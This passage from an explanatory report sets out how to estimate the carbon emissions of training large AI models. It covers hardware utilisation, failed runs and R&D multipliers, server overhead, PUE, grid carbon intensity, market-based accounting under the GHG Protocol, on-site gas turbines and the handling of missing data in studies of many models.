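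Multiplying compute by 1.5 instead of lowering utilisation gives the same total emissions but distorts emissions per FLOP. Emissions and compute both rise by half, so emissions per FLOP don't change, and a mixture-of-experts model appears as efficient per FLOP as an ordinary one. Lowering utilisation raises emissions per FLOP by half, which is correct if the slowdown is real.

Evidence from individual models is mixed. Wang and colleagues estimate 30 tonnes for OLMoE, a small mixture-of-experts model, but its developers disclosed 18. If the estimate came from compute, removing the correction would lower it to 20. Beam's steady utilisation of 21%, on the other hand, is about half of Llama 3.1 405B's, though Beam's faster chips probably explain part of the gap.

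Utilisation can also vary within one model's training. During a later stage of Beam's training, it fell to 13.7% on inputs of 32,000 tokens and 7.7% on inputs of 512,000. Some of this fall occurs because Reflection doesn't count attention operations when it calculates utilisation. An estimator who uses these values should leave attention out of F too.

### Failed runs and experiments

A can cover losses within the run that produced the released model, but not runs the developer abandoned or the smaller experiments that came before. Whether to include those depends on what the estimate should describe.

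Even the released model's run has several stages. Beam's main reinforcement learning campaign used about 10,500 GPUs for four weeks, or roughly 7.1 million GPU-hours, compared with 3.2 million for pretraining. An estimate limited to pretraining would leave out more than two-thirds of the GPU-hours used in these two stages.

The share of emissions that comes from the final run varies widely. Bashir, Grimaldi and colleagues (2026), in *Amortizing AI Training Carbon Footprint*, collected three examples:

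| Model | Final run's share of project emissions | Project emissions ÷ final run |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | 37% | 2.7 |
| OLMo | about 50% | 2 |
| Moshi, a speech model | 4% | 25 |

If BLOOM's 24.7 tonnes are 37% of the total, the whole project emitted about 67 tonnes. The OLMo share is less certain because the original figure may mean that development emitted half as much as training. In that case, the final run's share would be two-thirds and the multiplier would be 1.5.

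Wang and colleagues count only the run that produced the released model. They argue that developers often don't disclose their experiments systematically, and that emissions reports on Hugging Face normally describe the finished model. Another reason to leave experiments out of an estimate from compute is that the number of experiments can't be calculated from the final run's parameters and tokens, which determine only that run's compute.

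Extra running time is also hard to attribute when one set of experiments serves several models, as the architecture search behind the improved Transformer did. Assigning all of that time to one model would exaggerate its emissions, and assigning all of it to every model would count the same time repeatedly.

The argument for counting experiments is that the developer could not have produced the model without them, and that a failed run emits as much per kilowatt-hour as a successful one. Bashir and colleagues, who work at Amazon, cite ISO 14044, an international standard for assessing a product's environmental impact, which requires assessments to include every process that contributes significantly. A process can typically be excluded only if it accounts for less than 1% of energy or mass. In their three examples, research and development made up 50–96% of the total.

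Their practical proposal nevertheless starts with the final run, since developers can report that now. Developers would also state what they had left out and roughly how large it was. They could later include the experiments by using the ratio of the project's total GPU-hours to those of the final run. Many developers already keep the necessary records in experiment-tracking software, but outsiders don't have them.

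For commercial developers, the omitted part is probably large. In the Epoch AI guide *What you need to know about AI energy use*, Ostrovsky (2026) reports that AI companies use many times as much compute on experiments, dead ends and unreleased models as on final training runs. At OpenAI and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, final runs accounted for less than 25% of spending on R&D compute.

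Epoch AI's figure covers a company's whole research programme, including work on models it has yet to release, so multiplying every estimate for a closed model by four could make some estimates too high. For example, a fast-growing company may use much of this year's research compute on next year's larger models, and the ratio would then be too high for the model it has just released.

The multiplier also depends on how familiar the design is. Bashir and colleagues estimate 2 to 3 for well-understood architectures and up to 25 for new kinds of model. Moshi is at the top of that range because a new laboratory built it from scratch. A developer that trains five equally large models and releases only the last has a multiplier of at least 5, while one that releases all five can divide the running time of its experiments among them.

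Multiplying Llama 3.1 405B's disclosed 8,930 tonnes by 2 and by 25 gives about 18,000 and 223,000 tonnes. That range is much wider than the disagreement over A, and the model's parameters and training data can't narrow it. Without the developer's records, an outsider can estimate the final run's emissions and give a separate range for the project, but can't combine them into one reliable total.

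## How much electricity do servers, networks and cooling add?

An estimate that starts from chip power must also account for server overhead, s, and PUE. Server overhead covers CPUs, memory, server fans, storage and the switches that link the servers, while PUE covers cooling and power losses in the building.

PUE accounts for cooling and other facility overhead, but not for the electricity that the rest of the server and the network use. *LLaMA* (2023), Meta's paper on its first Llama models, multiplies GPU-hours by GPU power and a PUE of 1.1. The formula has no separate term for other hardware, so the extra 10% has to cover CPUs, memory, switches and cooling.

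### Published server allowances

The allowances in use differ by a factor of two. The table applies each to a training run whose accelerators used 1,000 MWh.

| Allowance | s | All computing equipment |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs only (*LLaMA*) | 1.00 | 1,000 MWh |
| Wang and colleagues, H100 | 1.27 | 1,270 MWh |
| Wang and colleagues, A100 | 1.31 | 1,310 MWh |
| Epoch AI, GB200 | 1.74 | 1,740 MWh |
| Epoch AI, model database | 1.82 | 1,820 MWh |
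| Epoch AI, Grok 4 | 2.03 | 2,030 MWh |

Wang and colleagues use a larger factor for the A100 because A100 servers draw less power, so the fixed 350 watts per server is a larger share of the total. Both rows assume eight GPUs per server.

The 1.82 multiplier in Epoch AI's model database is the 10.2 kW rating of Nvidia's H100 server divided by the 5.6 kW rating of its eight GPUs. For Grok 4, xAI's 2025 model, Epoch AI multiplies GPU power by 2.03 to account for all other hardware. That is probably the same 1.82 with another 11% added for switches and other equipment outside the servers.

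In Epoch AI's breakdown for the newer GB200, a server draws 1.53 times as much power as its GPUs alone, and equipment outside the server, such as switches and management computers, adds 14%. Both numbers come from Nvidia's specifications and reference design rather than from measurements.

Storage is a small part of the total. Faiz and colleagues cite 11.3 watts per terabyte for cloud storage. At that rate, the 1.6 terabytes of text used to train BLOOM would draw 18 watts, and even a petabyte of data and checkpoints would draw about as much power as one H100 server.

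### Rated and average power

Most of the gap arises because some factors describe rated power and others describe average power, and servers draw well below their ratings in training. Latif and colleagues point out that people estimating without measurements tend to assume either that everything around the GPUs runs at full power or that it uses none.

The 2.03 for Grok 4 looks extreme, but Epoch AI multiplies it by the GPUs' rated 700 watts and then takes three-quarters of the result as the average. Wang and colleagues multiply their smaller factor by an assumed average of 600 watts. The power of all computing equipment per H100 is therefore a fairer comparison than the factors:

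| Method | Power assumed per GPU | All computing equipment, per GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Rated GPU power only | 700 W | 700 W |
| Wang and colleagues | 600 W | 764 W |
| Epoch AI, Grok 4 | 525 W | 1,066 W |
| Measured, GPT-3 benchmark | – | 959 W |

The last row is the 7.67 kW per server that Newkirk and colleagues report for 64 servers, divided by the eight GPUs in each server. It includes a share of the network that connected them. Rated GPU power alone is 27% below this measurement, Wang and colleagues' method is 20% below it and Epoch AI's is 11% above it. One benchmark on one cluster can't establish which method is most accurate in general. A large site also has some equipment that the benchmark did not cover, so the true figure for a big training run may be closer to Epoch AI's.

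The benchmark also implies that s was about 1.5, if its GPUs drew about as much power as those that trained Olmo 3, which averaged 620–649 watts each. Estimates that start from the 700-watt rating should use about 1.37 instead, because the rating already overstates the GPUs' power draw. The factor of 2.03 does not apply to measured GPU power, because it is the ratio of two ratings.

No single value of s suits every stage of training, because the rest of the server keeps drawing power when the GPUs slow down. An idle H100 server draws 1.86 kW, of which its eight GPUs account for roughly 0.6 kW. The remaining 1.3 kW or so adds proportionally more when the GPUs are mostly idle than when they are busy. The GPUs that updated Olmo 3 during reinforcement learning averaged 212 watts each, and at that level s would be at least 1.75. Wang and colleagues' fixed allowance of 350 watts per server only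 partly accounts for this.

A developer can avoid the problem by measuring whole servers. For *OLMo* (2024), an earlier model in the same family, the developers recorded one server's power draw every 25 milliseconds, averaged it over the run and multiplied by the number of servers. Chips that train a model together do nearly the same work at the same time, so one server is a reasonable sample. If the reading covers the whole server, the developer only has to add the power used by switches and storage outside it.

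### Multipliers for site capacity

A larger multiplier appears in estimates of how much power AI data centres need. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, puts the world's AI data centre capacity at 29.6 GW at the end of 2025. The chips' rated power is 11.8 GW, and a multiplier of about 2.5 adds the power for everything else.

Epoch AI's breakdown for the GB200 gives nearly the same number, 2.44, which is the product of 1.53 for the server, 1.14 for other computing equipment and 1.4 for the building. Epoch AI calls the 1.4 a "peak" PUE because it describes a site running at maximum load, while an ordinary PUE is an average over a year.

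These multipliers estimate how large a grid connection a site needs if everything runs at its limit at once, but energy use depends on average power. For accelerators that used 1,000 MWh, a capacity multiplier of 2.5 gives a total of 2,500 MWh, whereas an s of 1.5 and a PUE of 1.2 give 1,800 MWh. The capacity multiplier would make the estimate 39% too high. Starting from the chips' rated power instead of their measured energy would make the error even larger.

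### What BLOOM's cluster used

*Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM, a 176B Parameter Language Model* (Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat, 2023) contains the best-known measurement of a whole training cluster. It reports how much power the cluster, located in France, drew with the servers off, with the servers on but unused, and during training.

| Part of the load | What it covers | Power | Share |
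|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | Network, storage and cooling, with servers off | 27 kW | 13.5% |
| Idle | Extra power with servers on but unused | 64 kW | 32% |
| Dynamic | Extra power while training BLOOM | 109 kW | 54.5% |
| **Total** | | **200 kW** | **100%** |

The three parts do not match the terms of the formula, so 200 divided by 109, or 1.83, is not a reliable combined allowance for servers and cooling. The idle part includes power drawn by the GPUs themselves, which belongs in P. The infrastructure part combines switches and storage, which belong in s, with cooling, which belongs in PUE.

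Luccioni and colleagues chose these measurements over a PUE because PUE does not add the power that servers use when idle. This is correct, since PUE counts an idle server as computing equipment. However, their total counts some electricity twice. They added 257 MWh for idle and infrastructure consumption to the 433 MWh they had calculated from the GPUs' rating, which already includes the power the GPUs would draw when idle.

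The measured 200 kW gives a way to check the total. Training lasted 2,838 hours, and at 200 kW the cluster would have used 568 MWh. The table sets this beside the other figures for the same run, all at 0.057 tonnes per MWh:

| Method | Electricity | Emissions |
|---|---|---|
| Rated GPU power only | 433 MWh | 24.7 t |
| The same, with *LLaMA*'s PUE of 1.1 | 477 MWh | 27 t |
| Measured power of the whole cluster × time | 568 MWh | 32 t |
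| Rated GPU power, with Wang and colleagues' allowances | 680 MWh | 39 t |
| Rated GPU power plus idle and infrastructure | 690 MWh | 39 t |

The 568 MWh figure is extrapolated from an average, but it is the only row based on the power the equipment actually drew. Counting only the GPUs at their rated power gives an estimate about a quarter too low, even though they drew less than that rating. Adding the usual allowances to the rated power makes the estimate about a fifth too high.

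Bashir and colleagues conclude from BLOOM's power breakdown that reporting only dynamic GPU power understates energy use by nearly half. That is true of the measured 109 kW but not of the published 433 MWh, which equals an average of 153 kW. Their broader point that figures covering only GPUs are lower bounds holds for BLOOM.

### How PUE is defined

Under ISO/IEC 30134-2, both energy totals in the PUE ratio must cover the same period. The standard allows operators to measure computing energy at different points, from the output of the backup power system to the input of the computing equipment. Measuring further upstream counts some distribution losses as computing energy, which lowers the PUE.

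The Green Grid, an industry group, introduced PUE in 2007, when the average in Uptime Institute's survey was 2.5. Early improvements, such as separating hot air from cold and letting rooms run warmer, were cheap. Progress has been slow since about 2014.

*Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) reports an average PUE of 1.52 across 644 responses. The average for respondents' largest sites was 1.45, and 23% of respondents worked at a site below 1.3. These averages give a small company's server room the same weight as a huge campus. Weighting sites by size lowers the average to 1.36, according to Uptime Institute's *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (2026), and new large sites often report 1.3 or less.

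The largest operators do better. Google reports an average power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.09 across its data centres in 2025, and Epoch AI describes Meta's efficiency as similar. Google says it uses 83% less overhead energy than the industry average, but overhead is only the part of PUE above 1, so its total electricity use for the same computing would be less than 30% lower.

There is less data on sites built specifically for AI. Epoch AI cites a US government-funded study that put their average PUE at 1.14 in 2023, compared with 1.43 for all American data centres. Many newer AI sites cool their chips with liquid, which carries heat away better than air and can work at higher temperatures. Donnellan and colleagues expect liquid cooling to lower average PUE only in the longer term, partly because operators are building many new sites in hot regions.

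### What a wrong PUE costs

Estimators' default values reflect these different averages. The next table uses an assumed 1,000 MWh for the accelerators and an assumed s of 1.5, which together give 1,500 MWh for all computing equipment.

| PUE | Where it comes from | Whole site |
|---|---|---|
| 1.09 | Google's average for 2025 | 1,635 MWh |
| 1.1 | *LLaMA* | 1,650 MWh |
| 1.2 | Wang and colleagues; Epoch AI for Grok 4 | 1,800 MWh |
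| 1.45 | *CLEER Dashboard* | 2,175 MWh |
| 1.52 | Average site in Uptime Institute's survey | 2,280 MWh |

The 1.45 is the default in Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard*, which estimates the energy used to run finished models and treats it as a US average. That is probably too high for a model trained by one of the largest cloud companies, and 1.1 is a better guess. A value of 1.2 is reasonable for a large AI site whose operator is unknown, and a university's older machine room could well be at 1.5.

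Using a PUE of 1.1 where 1.45 is correct would make the estimate 24% too low. Leaving out server overhead causes a larger error. With a PUE of 1.2 and no allowance for servers, the same run comes to 1,200 MWh instead of 1,800, which is a third too low. To make up the difference, an estimator would need a PUE of 1.8, higher than any average in Uptime Institute's survey since 2011.

### Where PUE misleads

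A published PUE is usually a yearly average for one site or for all of a company's sites, while a training run lasts weeks or months in one place. Cooling takes more power in summer and in hot climates. *Reviewing fleet average onsite water and infrastructure energy efficiency*, published on the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey's website, attributes part of the efficiency gap between operators to who controls the equipment. Companies that run their own servers can design the building and the machines together, while a landlord with many tenants has to cool whatever they install. Amazon Web Services, which did well in the comparison, paid for the research.

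PUE also rises when a site is partly empty, because some of the overhead is fixed. Suppose a building's overhead is a fixed 1 MW plus 10% of the computing load. With 10 MW of computing, its PUE is 1.2. With 5 MW, it is 1.3. A run in a newly opened data centre may therefore have a higher PUE than the operator will report once the site is full.

Electricity used by idle servers counts as computing, so leaving unused machines on can lower a site's PUE while raising its electricity use. *From Chips to Grids*, a study by the European technology think tank interface, makes a related criticism of European monitoring, which tracks PUE and total electricity but not how intensively operators use their AI hardware.

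Server fans make it hard to compare air-cooled and liquid-cooled sites. Nvidia's H100 servers contain 12 fan modules, and Newkirk and colleagues note that power metered at the server includes the fans, so they are counted as computing although they are used for cooling. Suppose a server draws 10 kW, including 1 kW for fans, and the building adds 2 kW. The total is 12 kW and the PUE is 1.2. If liquid cooling replaces the fans with pumps outside the server that use 0.3 kW, the total falls to 11.3 kW, but the PUE rises to 1.26. The switch also lowers s in the formula, so combining s from an air-cooled server with PUE from a liquid-cooled site would count some of the cooling twice.

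A low PUE can also come with high water use, because cooling a building by evaporating water takes less electricity than refrigeration does.

PUE covers what happens to electricity after it reaches the site. xAI's data centre in Memphis appears to have run mainly on mobile gas turbines while Grok 4 was training. A gas turbine loses much of its fuel's energy as heat, and a PUE based on electricity excludes that loss, as it would for a distant power station. The electricity's carbon intensity should include the emissions from that lost energy.

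## Which carbon intensity applies when the training site is unknown?

The choice of grid can change an estimate more than any plausible choice of PUE or server overhead. BLOOM was trained in France on electricity with a carbon intensity of 57 grams of CO2e per kWh, while the published estimate for GPT-3 uses 429 grams. A training run that used 1,000 MWh would therefore be estimated at 57 tonnes with the first figure and 429 tonnes with the second, a factor of 7.5.

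Bashir and colleagues compare emissions of 25 tonnes for BLOOM with 502 tonnes for GPT-3, both excluding data-centre overhead, and attribute most of the gap to the grid. The figures support this, since GPT-3's computing equipment used about 2.7 times as much electricity as the published figure for BLOOM, and its grid was about 7.5 times as carbon-intensive. Multiplying the two ratios gives the 20-fold difference in emissions.

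However, only BLOOM's figure of 57 grams is for a known site. OpenAI trained GPT-3 in a Microsoft data centre whose location it did not publish, and the 429 grams used for GPT-3 is the US average for 2020. Carbon intensity varies widely between American grids. Chen, Gao and Zou (2026), in *Green AI Carbon Optimizer*, use 120 grams per kWh for Oregon, and *Quantifying the Carbon Emissions of Machine Learning* (2019) gives 737 for Iowa. At those intensities, training GPT-3, which used 1,287 MWh, would have emitted 154 or 948 tonnes instead of 552.

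### The usual fallbacks

Estimators normally use the most specific location they can find, in this order:

1. the site or carbon intensity that the developer reports
2. the region of the data centres that the developer probably used
3. the developer's home country
4. the world average

Wang and colleagues combine the two middle options. If a model's description gives no location, they infer one from the organisation's computing infrastructure or from its affiliation. They use the world average of 0.445 kg per kWh only when both are unclear.

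World averages differ little between sources. Luccioni and Hernandez-Garcia use 0.475, while Chen and colleagues use 0.473 in one calculation and 0.500 in another. The location of AI training matters more, because training is not spread across countries in the same way as electricity use. In Luccioni and Hernandez-Garcia's survey, the 95 models with known locations had an average carbon intensity of 0.372, so the world average of 0.475 would have been 28% too high. About half of those models were trained in the United States and 18 in China. The survey covers papers up to 2021, and the largest recent runs may be distributed differently.

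A world average carbon intensity is especially unreliable for estimating electricity use from reported emissions. Chen and colleagues make this estimate by dividing emissions by 0.5 kg per kWh. For BLOOM, this would give about 49 MWh, a ninth of the published 433 MWh.

### Testing the home-country rule

To show how well a national average works, the table takes six models with published emissions and replaces each model's own carbon intensity with the US average. It uses the US value of 0.429 from Patterson and colleagues for the four Google models, and the value of 0.385 from *LLaMA* for OPT and BLOOM.

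| Model | Emissions with its own carbon intensity | With the US average | US average ÷ own |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 47 t | 37 t | 0.8 |
| Meena | 96 t | 100 t | 1.0 |
| Switch Transformer | 59 t | 77 t | 1.3 |
| OPT | 82 t | 137 t | 1.7 |
| GShard | 4.3 t | 10.3 t | 2.4 |
| BLOOM | 27 t | 183 t | 6.8 |

The US average carbon intensity is a good estimate for Meena, a tolerable one for T5 and Switch Transformer, and a poor one for GShard, even though Google, an American company, trained all four. The four runs had carbon intensities from 0.18 to 0.55 kg per kWh, so an estimator who knows all of a developer's data centres, but not which one it used, could still be wrong by a factor of three.

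Neither a developer's headquarters nor the place where it later runs its model shows where training took place. Hugging Face, which has its headquarters in New York, led the BLOOM project, but the training ran on Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer. According to *BLOOM* (2022), the team tested the finished model in Google's us-central1 cloud region in Iowa.

*LLaMA* applies the US average carbon intensity to BLOOM and OPT to compare the models as if they had all been trained in the same data centre. This is a sensible way to compare efficiency, but the resulting tonnes are not estimates of what each run actually emitted. Meta's figures for its own LLaMA models also use the US average rather than the carbon intensity of the actual training location.

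In *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising*, Morand, Névéol and Ligozat (2025) apply the home-country rule in their estimates. They assign GPT-4 the average US carbon intensity because the model's authors work in the United States. At that intensity, generating the 32.8 GWh they estimate for its training emitted about 12,200 tonnes. At Chen and colleagues' carbon intensity for Oregon, it would have emitted about 3,900 tonnes.

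Cloud computing weakens the rule further, because a developer can rent chips on another continent as easily as at home. Chen and colleagues calculate the emissions of one job, eight A100s running for 100 hours, in different cloud regions:

| Cloud region | Carbon intensity (kg per kWh) | PUE | Emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montréal, Google | 0.022 | 1.10 | 7.7 kg |
| Stockholm, Amazon | 0.040 | 1.10 | 14 kg |
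| Oregon, Google | 0.120 | 1.10 | 42 kg |
| Singapore, Amazon | 0.410 | 1.35 | 177 kg |
| Sydney, Amazon | 0.680 | 1.25 | 272 kg |

An outsider using the US average of 0.385 kg/kWh and a PUE of 1.15 would estimate the job's emissions at 142 kg for any American developer. That estimate is 18 times too high if the developer rented computing capacity in Montréal and about half the correct value if it rented in Sydney.

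For a developer that rents its chips, the cloud provider's regions are better evidence of the training site than the developer's address. If several regions are possible, the estimator should calculate emissions for each and publish the range, because an average would hide how much the estimate depends on location.

### National or regional average

When the region is known, a regional carbon intensity figure is usually better than a national one, but regional figures are not always available. Luccioni and Hernandez-Garcia found figures for areas smaller than a state in the US but only a national figure for China.

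Grid boundaries also differ from political ones, which makes it hard to choose a region. The 2019 figure for Iowa is 0.737 kg per kWh, but Patterson and colleagues give 0.478 for the local grid at Google's Iowa data centre in December 2020. The estimate for a training run that used 1,000 MWh would be 737 tonnes with the first figure and 478 tonnes with the second. Some of the difference may come from the year and some from the grid boundaries each source uses, since electricity crosses state lines.

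### Yearly or hourly

An old carbon intensity factor can overstate a recent run's emissions. The next table applies four versions of the US average carbon intensity to GPT-3's 1,287 MWh. Morand and colleagues' value is their emissions figure for GPT-4 divided by their electricity figure.

| Source of the US average | Carbon intensity (kg per kWh) | GPT-3's emissions |
|---|---|---|
| *Carbontracker* (2020), for 2017 | 0.449 | 578 t |
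| Patterson and colleagues, for 2020 | 0.429 | 552 t |
| *LLaMA* | 0.385 | 495 t |
| Morand and colleagues | 0.372 | 479 t |

The last value is 17% below the first. The right year to use is the year of training, not the year of the estimate. Rottenberg and colleagues reprint an estimate of 7,200 MWh and 3,088 tonnes for GPT-4, which came out in 2023. Dividing the emissions by the electricity gives 0.429 tonnes per MWh, so the estimate evidently uses the 2020 average.

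Hourly factors matter most for jobs that run for only part of the day. Suppose a grid emits 0.2 kg per kWh during 12 sunny hours and 0.6 kg during the other 12. A job that uses 1,000 MWh only in the sunny hours emits 200 tonnes. If it spreads the same electricity evenly over all 24 hours, it emits 400 tonnes, which matches an estimate based on the daily average.

Large training runs normally continue day and night for weeks, so hourly data would change their totals little. The season can matter more. If the grid is 15% dirtier than its yearly average during a two-month run, using the yearly average makes the estimate 13% too low. Patterson and colleagues consider Google's monthly averages close enough. Outsiders need the training dates to use monthly figures, and few developers publish those dates.

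### Direct or life-cycle emissions

A direct factor counts the gases that power stations release when they burn fuel. A life-cycle factor adds the emissions from extracting and transporting the fuel and from building the power stations. Wind turbines burn nothing, so their direct emissions are zero. The lowest value that Luccioni and Hernandez-Garcia give for renewable sources is 11 grams per kWh, which would add 11 tonnes to the estimate for a 1,000 MWh run.

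On a very clean grid, the choice of carbon intensity value can largely determine the estimate. Chen and colleagues use 22 grams per kWh for Montréal. The lowest value in Luccioni and Hernandez-Garcia's range for Canadian provinces is 1.3 grams, probably for Quebec, where hydropower supplies nearly all electricity. For the eight-GPU job, the two values give 7.7 kg and 0.5 kg. The values may differ because one includes life-cycle emissions and the other only direct emissions.

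The effect is much smaller on an average grid. Wang and colleagues take their country factors from a life-cycle dataset published by Ember, an energy think tank, and Our World in Data. Their world average, 0.445, comes from the International Energy Agency, whose factors normally cover only emissions from burning fuel. Ember's world average, which Chen and colleagues cite, is 0.473, about 6% higher. Models whose training location is unknown may therefore get a slightly lower factor than they would if Wang and colleagues had used life-cycle values throughout.

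Even with a life-cycle factor for electricity, the estimate still leaves out the manufacture of the accelerators.

### Average or marginal

All the factors so far are averages, calculated by dividing a grid's total emissions by its total electricity. A marginal factor measures how much emissions change when demand rises or falls. The two can differ because wind, solar and nuclear plants usually produce as much as they can, while gas or coal plants adjust their output to meet demand.

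A grid that gets 80% of its electricity from plants with no direct emissions and 20% from gas plants at 0.4 kg per kWh has an average carbon intensity of 0.08 kg per kWh. If the gas plants supply all the extra electricity for a training run, the marginal intensity is 0.4 kg per kWh. The estimated emissions of a run that uses 1,000 MWh are then 80 tonnes using the average intensity and 400 tonnes using the marginal intensity.

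If gas plants emitting 0.4 kg per kWh had supplied the extra electricity for both BLOOM and GPT-3, BLOOM's 433 MWh would have caused about 173 tonnes of emissions instead of 25, and GPT-3's 1,287 MWh about 515 tonnes instead of 552. Most of BLOOM's advantage from the French grid would disappear. These figures are only illustrative, because the plants that responded to either run are unknown.

The main argument for average factors is that if every customer on a grid uses them, the customers' emissions sum to the grid's total, without gaps or double counting. Average factors also come from records of fuel and generation, so two people using the same data should get the same result. They suit estimates of a training run's share of the grid's emissions, and companies divide up emissions the same way in their annual reports.

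Marginal factors are better for decisions, such as choosing between two sites or whether to delay a run by a week, because they estimate how each choice would change emissions. Average factors can mislead here. Moving a run to a grid with a lower average carbon intensity does not reduce emissions if the same kind of gas plant would have to increase its output on either grid.

Nobody can observe what would have happened without the run, so an estimator has to model it, and the answer depends on the period considered. In the short term, existing plants meet the extra demand, and their emissions per extra kWh are called the operating margin. Over several years, lasting demand also leads companies to build new plants, whose emissions per kWh are called the build margin. With an operating margin of 0.4 kg per kWh and a build margin of 0.1 kg per kWh, 1,000 MWh could count as 100 to 400 tonnes,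 depending on how much weight each margin gets.

The Greenhouse Gas (GHG) Protocol, whose standards most large companies use to report emissions, has not settled the weights; slides it prepared for one of its working groups list them among the open questions. The build margin should probably get more weight for a new data centre that will run for decades than for a single run in an existing one. If another job would have used the same chips at the same time, cancelling one run would hardly change electricity demand.

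An estimate made after training, without logs, should normally use average carbon intensity. Marginal carbon intensity is also useful for judging a choice of site or timing, but it measures something different and should not go into the same total.

### Location-based and market-based accounting

GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026) defines the two methods companies use to report emissions from the electricity they buy. The location-based method uses the average carbon intensity of the grid where the company operates. The market-based method uses the carbon intensity of the electricity the company has contracted for, regardless of which power stations supply its site.

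The usual contract in market-based accounting is a certificate for one MWh of renewable generation. A company that buys enough certificates to cover its annual electricity use can report zero market-based emissions, as Meta did for Llama 3.1 405B. Meta also reported the model's location-based emissions, which were 8,930 tonnes.

Critics object to certificates that match electricity use only over a whole year. Suppose a data centre uses 100 MWh by day and 100 MWh by night, and its owner buys certificates for 200 MWh of solar power. With annual matching, the owner can report zero emissions, although no solar plant was generating at night. Hourly matching would cover only the daytime half, so the owner would have to report 50 tonnes if the night-time electricity counted at 0.5 kg per kWh.

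Google already used hourly matching in the figures it gave Patterson and colleagues. It deducted only clean energy that it had bought on the same local grid for the same hour. In Iowa, this lowered the carbon intensity from 0.478 to 0.080 kg per kWh, helped by strong winds at night. The same proportional reduction would leave Llama 3.1 405B with about 1,500 tonnes instead of zero. Meta's real figure could be higher or lower, depending on when and where the energy it bought was generated.

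Outsiders can estimate only the location-based figure with any confidence, because a market-based one depends on contracts they rarely see. They also need to check which method produced any factor they borrow. For models trained on a company's own infrastructure, Luccioni and Hernandez-Garcia used company reports that could include local renewable purchases. Patterson and colleagues also reported totals for GShard and Switch Transformer net of Google's purchases, although they say this made little or no difference at the sites involved.

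### The revision of the GHG Protocol's rules

The current rules for purchased electricity date from 2015. They require a location-based figure and, where contracts exist, a market-based one. Contracts must match consumption as closely in time as possible, which in practice allows annual matching.

In October 2025 the GHG Protocol proposed stricter rules for the market-based method. Large organisations would have to match their contracts to their consumption hour by hour, and contracted plants would have to be able to deliver power to the place of use. The emissions rate for electricity without a contract would be that of generation nobody else had claimed or, where no such figure exists, a rate based on fossil fuels.

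The consultation drew nearly 1,100 responses from 56 countries. Support for hourly matching was low, especially among companies and industry groups. Many respondents feared that higher costs would discourage companies from buying clean energy at all. Others wanted rules strict enough to make companies pay for new clean power stations, and some thought the proposed exemptions would make the rules less effective.

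The proposals also cover the location-based method, which matters more to outside estimators. Companies would have to use the most precise emission factor that is free, public and from a credible source. Respondents were divided on this requirement, partly because the most precise factor is not always the most accurate.

GHG Protocol's *Independent Standard Board* (2026), the minutes of a meeting on 14 July, records an informal poll in which a large majority of members favoured developing two separate market-based measures. The secretariat had linked the measures to two competing views. One is that companies should match clean energy to their use in time and place and help to pay for new capacity. The other is that matching should be annual and geographic boundaries wide or unlimited, so that more companies take part. The board made no formal decision on the measures and has not decided whether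 companies would have to report both.

The GHG Protocol originally planned to publish its final rules in 2027, but it is now writing a joint standard with the International Organization for Standardization. According to its FAQ on the plan, it will hold another consultation in the second quarter of 2027 and publish in the last quarter of 2028 (GHG Protocol, 2026). Until then, a developer can still use annual certificates to report zero market-based emissions.

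Some companies may have to disclose more before that. *New climate standards could expose gaps in corporate '100% renewable' tariffs* (Wright, 2026) reports that new requirements from the Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi), which assesses companies' climate targets, will make major energy users disclose how closely their electricity use matches renewable generation hour by hour. This would help readers judge a claim of zero emissions, but it would not reveal where a particular model was trained.

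### Power generated on site

A grid factor does not apply to a data centre that generates its own electricity. The best-known case is xAI's site in Memphis, which uses mobile gas turbines. One estimate for Grok 4 uses 0.49 kg per kWh, while another method defaults to 0.64 for on-site gas. For the same electricity use, the higher value gives an emissions estimate 31% larger. Using the US average of 0.385 would give an estimate 21% lower than with 0.49 and 40% lower than with 0.64.

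Much of the difference could come from the turbines' assumed efficiency. Burning natural gas releases about 0.2 kg of CO2 for each kWh of heat. A turbine that turns 41% of the heat into electricity therefore emits about 0.49 kg per kWh of electricity, and one that turns 31% into electricity emits about 0.64 kg. Large gas power stations emit less because they use the turbine's exhaust heat to drive a second, steam-powered turbine. At 58% efficiency, they emit about 0.35 kg per kWh. Small mobile units usually lack the second stage and become less efficient when they run below full power.

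Methane leaks can produce a gap of similar size. Natural gas is mostly methane, and Luccioni and Hernandez-Garcia give methane 28 times the warming effect of CO2 over a century. Burning one kilogram of methane produces 2.75 kg of CO2. If another 0.02 kg escapes from wells and pipelines, it adds the equivalent of 0.56 kg of CO2, or about 20%. A direct factor of 0.49 would become a life-cycle factor of about 0.59.

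Before using a published factor, an estimator should therefore find out the type of turbine and whether the factor includes leaks. PUE still applies, since the turbines power the cooling as well as the computers. If the site also draws on the grid, the two sources need separate factors. A site that gets 70% of its electricity from turbines at 0.49 kg per kWh and 30% from a grid at 0.385 kg per kWh would average about 0.46 kg per kWh.

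On-site generation also changes how the company reports its emissions, because gas burned in its own turbines counts under Scope 1. The location-based and market-based methods cover only purchased electricity, so renewable certificates cannot reduce the turbines' reported emissions to zero.

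## How are missing inputs filled in for thousands of models?

Someone estimating one model's emissions can search its technical report for the chip, the region and the number of tokens, but a study of thousands of models needs rules for filling the gaps. Wang and colleagues estimated training emissions for 5,227 popular models on Hugging Face, although only 292 had a usable emissions figure and only 15 disclosed their electricity use.

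Other researchers leave most missing inputs blank. Morand and colleagues started with 897 models in Epoch AI's database and estimated emissions for only 234. They had the running time and number of chips for 131 of these, and the compute and type of chip for the other 103. This avoids many guesses, but the results cover only the better-documented models.

### Collecting the data

Wang and colleagues began with the 6,638 Hugging Face repositories that had at least 5,000 downloads in August 2025. A program collected their descriptions and configuration files, and GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, turned the text into standard entries. It matched different spellings of chip names, determined whether a stated time meant elapsed hours or GPU-hours, and searched the web for technical reports. When several sources gave a value, the researchers preferred a direct disclosure, then a value derived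 from a configuration file, then one from a paper.

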